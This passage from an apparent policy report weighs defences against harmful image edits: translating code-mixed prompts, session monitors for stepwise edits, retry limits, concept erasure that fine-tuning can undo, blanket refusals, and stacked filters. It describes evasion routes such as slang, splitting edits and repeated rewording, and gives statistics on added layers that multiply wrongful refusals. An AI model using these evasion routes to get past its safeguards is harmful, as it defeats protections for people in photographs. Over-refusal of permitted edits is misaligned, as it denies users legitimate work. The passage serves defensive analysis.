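Translation lets an operator keep its English filter. Villa and colleagues suggest detecting requests in other languages and translating them into one the filter handles well. They also suggest having the language model translate the request carefully before judging it.

Rastogi and colleagues in effect tried translation as a remedy in their code-mixing test. Translation alone barely changed how many prompts ShieldGemma and Perspective API flagged, but the original and translated versions of a prompt often got different verdicts. An operator could therefore check both and block a request if either is flagged.

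| Prompts flagged | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language original only checked | 4.90% | 20.63% |
| English translation only checked | 5.46% | 20.93% |
| Both checked, flagged in at least one | 7.03% | 25.90% |

Checking both would have increased flags by 43% for ShieldGemma and 26% for Perspective API over checking the original alone. Every prompt in the test had produced a picture that a student judged harmful, so most of the extra flags would be useful. Checking both would also flag more harmless requests, which the test did not include. Some of the gain may come simply from checking two wordings. If so, also checking an English paraphrase of an English prompt would help in the same way.

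Training a filter on the language people use is a more lasting remedy, because it doesn't depend on a translator that may lose the slang. The best evidence is the dialect experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which training on equal amounts of text from six varieties of English removed the gap between them. For mixed-language requests, PLACES shows how a developer could collect the text, with 20,553 different prompts from 524 people. At an average of $120 to $150 each, those people would have received about $63,000 to $79,000 in total, or $3 to $4 per prompt, not counting payments to supervisors and researchers' time.

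That is a small sum for a large AI company. The work is harder to repeat because it took 12 weeks of close supervision, and its coverage of slang will go out of date. A developer would also need harmless prompts from the same communities, because PLACES contains only prompts that led to a harmful picture. A filter trained on its Hausa prompts and on harmless English ones might learn to treat Hausa itself as a warning sign.

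Local testing can also reveal that a filter's rule is wrong, which more training data would not correct. Students in Nigeria, for instance, flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are associated with witchcraft. A developer then has to decide whether the filter should cover such a harm.

### Keeping track of a series of edits

A filter can detect a harmful series more easily if it checks each new request together with the earlier ones. Leng and colleagues built such a monitor for their hateful picture stories. Before each new picture, a separate language model received every request so far and could stop the session. The team tested it on 110 hateful stories and 110 harmless ones that closely resembled them. In one pair, the hateful story ends with a hunter making a racist remark about three children, and the harmless one ends with a park ranger saying it is a perfect day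 for a hike.

The monitor caught 107 of the hateful stories (97.3%) and wrongly stopped 2 of the harmless ones (1.82%). In a second test, the user supplied the first picture, as in most edits of real people, and the monitor received it along with the requests. It caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and wrongly stopped none of 990 harmless ones.

Much of this success came from seeing the user's requests. The same language model caught only 67.5% of the 969 stories when it saw the finished pictures without those requests. A method that described the pictures before judging them reached 80.2%, well below the monitor's rate. The monitor also stops the session before the last picture is generated.

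Leng and colleagues did not test sexualised edits. Several requests that change one person's clothes in the same direction are easier to recognise as harmful together than one at a time, so the method may well work for them, but the catch rate could be quite different. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because 2 errors in 110 stories are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 6%. At the measured rate of 1.82%, an operator would wrongly stop 18,200 of every million harmless sessions, though most real sessions would look much less like a hateful story than the test ones did.

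For Images 2.5, OpenAI checks the picture and the request together, which should catch some harmful edits, but the system card describes reviewing whole conversations only for biological misuse.

#### Comparing the first picture with the last

For edits to a real person's photograph, a filter can measure how much the result differs from the original. In the invented series of five edits described earlier, no picture reached the classifier's threshold, but a second rule limiting the rise in score since the upload to 0.30 would have blocked the third edit. The rule would work equally well if the user asked for the whole change at once.

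Lee and colleagues used a related comparison to grade their test of four-turn editing. Their AI judges received the pictures from all four turns and used the earlier ones to identify what the edits had added. The judges still had to base their decisions on what the final picture showed. That is reasonable for nudity, but it would miss the removal of a hijab. A filter meant to protect people in photographs would have to treat the change itself as the violation.

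Such a filter would also refuse many legitimate edits. A woman would exceed the limit if she edited a photograph of herself to see how a swimsuit would look on her, and so would a shop that photographed a model in one outfit and edited in the rest of its summer range. The filter can't distinguish these edits from a stranger's edits to the same photographs.

#### Noticing repeated attempts

People trying to get past a filter often send many versions of one request. Villa and colleagues suggest that companies look for unusually similar requests in a row, especially if refusals and successes alternate. A designer adjusting a lampshade may also send twenty similar requests, but the filter would rarely refuse any.

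Limiting retries can help even if the filter does not improve. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, suspending a user after five attempts instead of thirty would cut the chance of at least one prohibited picture from 60% to 14%. The limit does little against someone with several accounts, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge.

They also propose the simpler measure of storing each refused request for a limited time and refusing exact copies immediately. DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a request it had just refused, which this would prevent. The time limit keeps mistaken refusals from becoming permanent.

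### Making the model unable to draw it

Developers try to make generators unable to produce sexual pictures, either by removing such pictures from the training data or by altering the model after training. If this works, a user can't get a sexual picture by rewording the request or splitting it into steps.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, does both. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and known child sexual abuse material, from the training data for its FLUX.2 models. The company then trained the models further to suppress certain concepts. This extra training covered edits of uploaded photographs as well as written requests, according to *FLUX.2 dev*, the model card for one of the models.

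An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models before release with nearly 4,000 prompts. Its prompts for new pictures included direct requests, indirect language and altered spelling. Its editing tests included attempts to undress a person. Human labellers judged the pictures. The extra training reduced what the company calls vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the five released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular downloadable models.

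Those are large improvements, and people checked the pictures. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and published the results only as comparisons with other models or earlier versions. A 77% reduction could mean a fall from 80% of prompts to about 18%, or from 8% to about 2%. A company deciding whether to use the model would need to know which.

Removing sexual pictures from the training data has a more basic limit too. Black Forest Labs points out that a model can combine individually lawful features into an unlawful picture. Photographs of beaches and bare heads are ordinary training material, so a model trained without pornography could still put a colleague in a bikini or remove a woman's hijab. The more nudity a developer removes, the less useful the model is likely to be for life drawing or medical illustration.

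#### Erased concepts can return

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. Many methods do this by changing how the model responds to words associated with the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that the words may stop working while the model keeps its ability to draw the concept, and cites research that recovered erased concepts without using any text. Its method therefore specifies what the model should draw in place of the concept, so that erasure depends less on particular words.

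People who download an image model often train it further on a few pictures of their own, for example to teach it a drawing style or what their dog looks like. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that this ordinary training can also weaken or even reverse erasure.

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads, components that control which parts of the input influence each other. Some heads hardly change during further training. When a developer erases a concept by altering those heads, later training tends to pull them back towards their original state, and the concept can return. Their method identifies the stable heads, leaves them unchanged and erases the concept from the rest of the model. They report that erased concepts then returned less readily under several common kinds of further training. They aimed to make erasure survive further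 training for unrelated purposes, which is easier than stopping someone who deliberately retrains the model on sexual pictures.

### Refusing a whole class of edits

A company can refuse every edit of a certain kind without trying to work out what the user intends. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not allow any edits to realistic photographs of children, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Because the photograph triggers the refusal, users can't get around it by using a euphemism, writing in Yoruba or splitting the edit into small steps. The rule also blocks harmless edits, such as a parent's request to brighten a child's birthday photograph.

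A rule like this depends on the classifier that decides which photographs it covers. OpenAI tested its classifier on close to 4,000 pictures, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. It recognised 97% of those, or about 1,080, and missed about 33. Its precision for children was 0.80, so it must also have wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as realistic children. OpenAI had tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases and warned that it might refuse edits for younger-looking adults. Children probably make up a smaller share of uploads in ordinary use than the 28% in this test, so a larger share of the refusals would be wrong.

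For adults, the equivalent would be to refuse any edit that changes a real person's clothing. X introduced a narrower ban on revealing clothing just as the share of such pictures from Grok fell sharply, but users soon asked for sexualised changes that the ban did not mention. A ban on all clothing changes would leave fewer gaps and would cover the removal of a hijab, but it would also end virtual fitting rooms and costume design from photographs.

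A class refusal is hard for users to get around, but the company can drop it at any time and has commercial reasons to narrow it. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but from GPT-4o onwards it allowed pictures of adult public figures, with an opt-out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's then head of model behaviour, describes a move away from "blanket refusals" towards rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. OpenAI also said it would consider allowing edits to photographs of children later.

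### Why another layer adds less than it seems

Since no single remedy is reliable, companies combine several. Suppose a generator has three layers and each misses 10% of prohibited requests. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three layers miss the same requests, 10% still get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prohibited requests get past every layer, and each layer independently misses 50 of the other 950. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 50 requests now get through all three, compared with 1 if all the errors were independent.

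The errors of OpenAI's two filter layers for Images 2.0 were nearly independent. In standard mode, the prompt layer missed 22.8% of violating pictures and the image layer missed 12.7%. If those errors had been fully independent, 2.9% of violating pictures, or about 20, would have got past both layers. In fact 3.9%, or 27, did. In thinking mode, the expected figure was 12.0% and the actual figure was 12.5%. It probably helped that one layer assessed the words and the other assessed the picture.

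That result applies to a fixed set of prompts, though. A person who keeps rewording a request until it works is searching for the cases that every layer misses. Layers can also miss the same cases because they enforce the same definition. If a company's rules treat only nudity as intimate, every layer built on those rules will allow edits that remove a woman's hijab.

Adding filter layers reduces the amount of prohibited content that gets through but increases wrongful refusals. If three layers each wrongly refuse 2% of permitted requests and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Independent errors help the layers catch more prohibited content, but they also lead to more wrongful refusals than overlapping errors would.

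OpenAI measured both effects when it tested GPT-4o's image generation with and without the chat model's own ability to refuse. The filters on prompts and pictures stayed on throughout.

| Test set | Unsafe results, without → with the extra layer | Wrong refusals, without → with the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' prompts, all topics | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Human-written prompts, erotic content | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
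| Automatic prompts, all topics | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Automatic prompts, erotic content | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Realistic everyday scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the extra layer prevented about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the wrong refusals. The category of erotic content written by people had 364 examples. If both percentages are shares of all 364, the layer prevented about 3 unsafe results and added about 10 wrong refusals.

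The extra layer made little difference in either direction in the everyday scenarios, which OpenAI chose to resemble real use. Tests made of difficult prompts therefore exaggerate how often such a layer will affect an ordinary user. It will mostly affect people whose work regularly comes close to the rules, such as artists, sex educators and swimwear sellers. OpenAI has since replaced this model, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't describe its current filters.

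### Delay, expense and privacy

Checks on pictures take longer than checks on words because the generator has to make the picture first. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 issued most of its refusals within 5 seconds, but a small group came after about 12.5 seconds, probably from a check on the finished picture. By then the company had already paid to generate a picture it would not deliver, so early checks save money even if a later one would have caught the same request.

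Rewriting also takes time. DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2, possibly because its language model had to process the request before any filter checked it. Villa and colleagues recommend delaying quick refusals so they take as long as successful requests, because a quick refusal can show an attacker which layer caught the request. People whose requests were wrongly refused would then wait longer too.

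The computing power a check needs depends on its size and how often it runs. A blocklist takes almost no computation, while a conversation monitor needs a language model to process a growing history at every turn. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If a check took one machine one second, running it once per image would occupy about 6,600 machines around the clock.

Catching step-by-step edits also requires a company to keep more information about its users. The monitor that Leng and colleagues tested needs only the current session. To recognise a series of edits spread over several days, or a suspended user with a new account, a company would have to keep requests and pictures for longer and link them to people. The pictures are especially sensitive because a photograph kept for comparison may show someone who never agreed to have it uploaded or stored.

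Automatic review can also lead to human review. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts. If the same were done for sexual content, staff might look at someone's private pictures of themselves after a false alarm. Villa and colleagues also cite research showing that systems which compare requests to detect attacks can leak information from one user to another. A company can reduce these risks by deleting the history when a session ends, but it can then no longer detect a series of requests that continues in the next session.

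### Models that anyone can download

Most of these remedies work only on a service the company runs itself. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out every filter, and nobody else will know how many times they tried. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that people can use such models without its oversight, and that it can't withdraw every copy if someone discovers a weakness after release.

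Changes to the model itself remain in downloaded copies, so training-data filtering and concept erasure matter more for downloadable models than for hosted services. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, because a person would need more expertise, data and computing power. But its evaluation did not measure how well they survive deliberate retraining. Li and colleagues found that even ordinary adaptation can bring an erased concept back, which gives reason to doubt the company's expectation.

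The company also uses licences to prohibit unlawful use of its most capable downloadable models and to require people to run filters with them. It released two smaller FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't require filters, and reported that its smaller models had the fewest vulnerabilities. A licence can influence a business that has something to lose, but it won't stop an anonymous user who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

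The remaining option is to control distribution. People who retrain a model to produce sexual pictures often share the result as a small add-on file, which others can use without doing any training themselves. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models, and says that the sharing sites Hugging Face and CivitAI are getting better at moderating add-ons intended for non-consensual intimate pictures. Removing an add-on makes it harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have.
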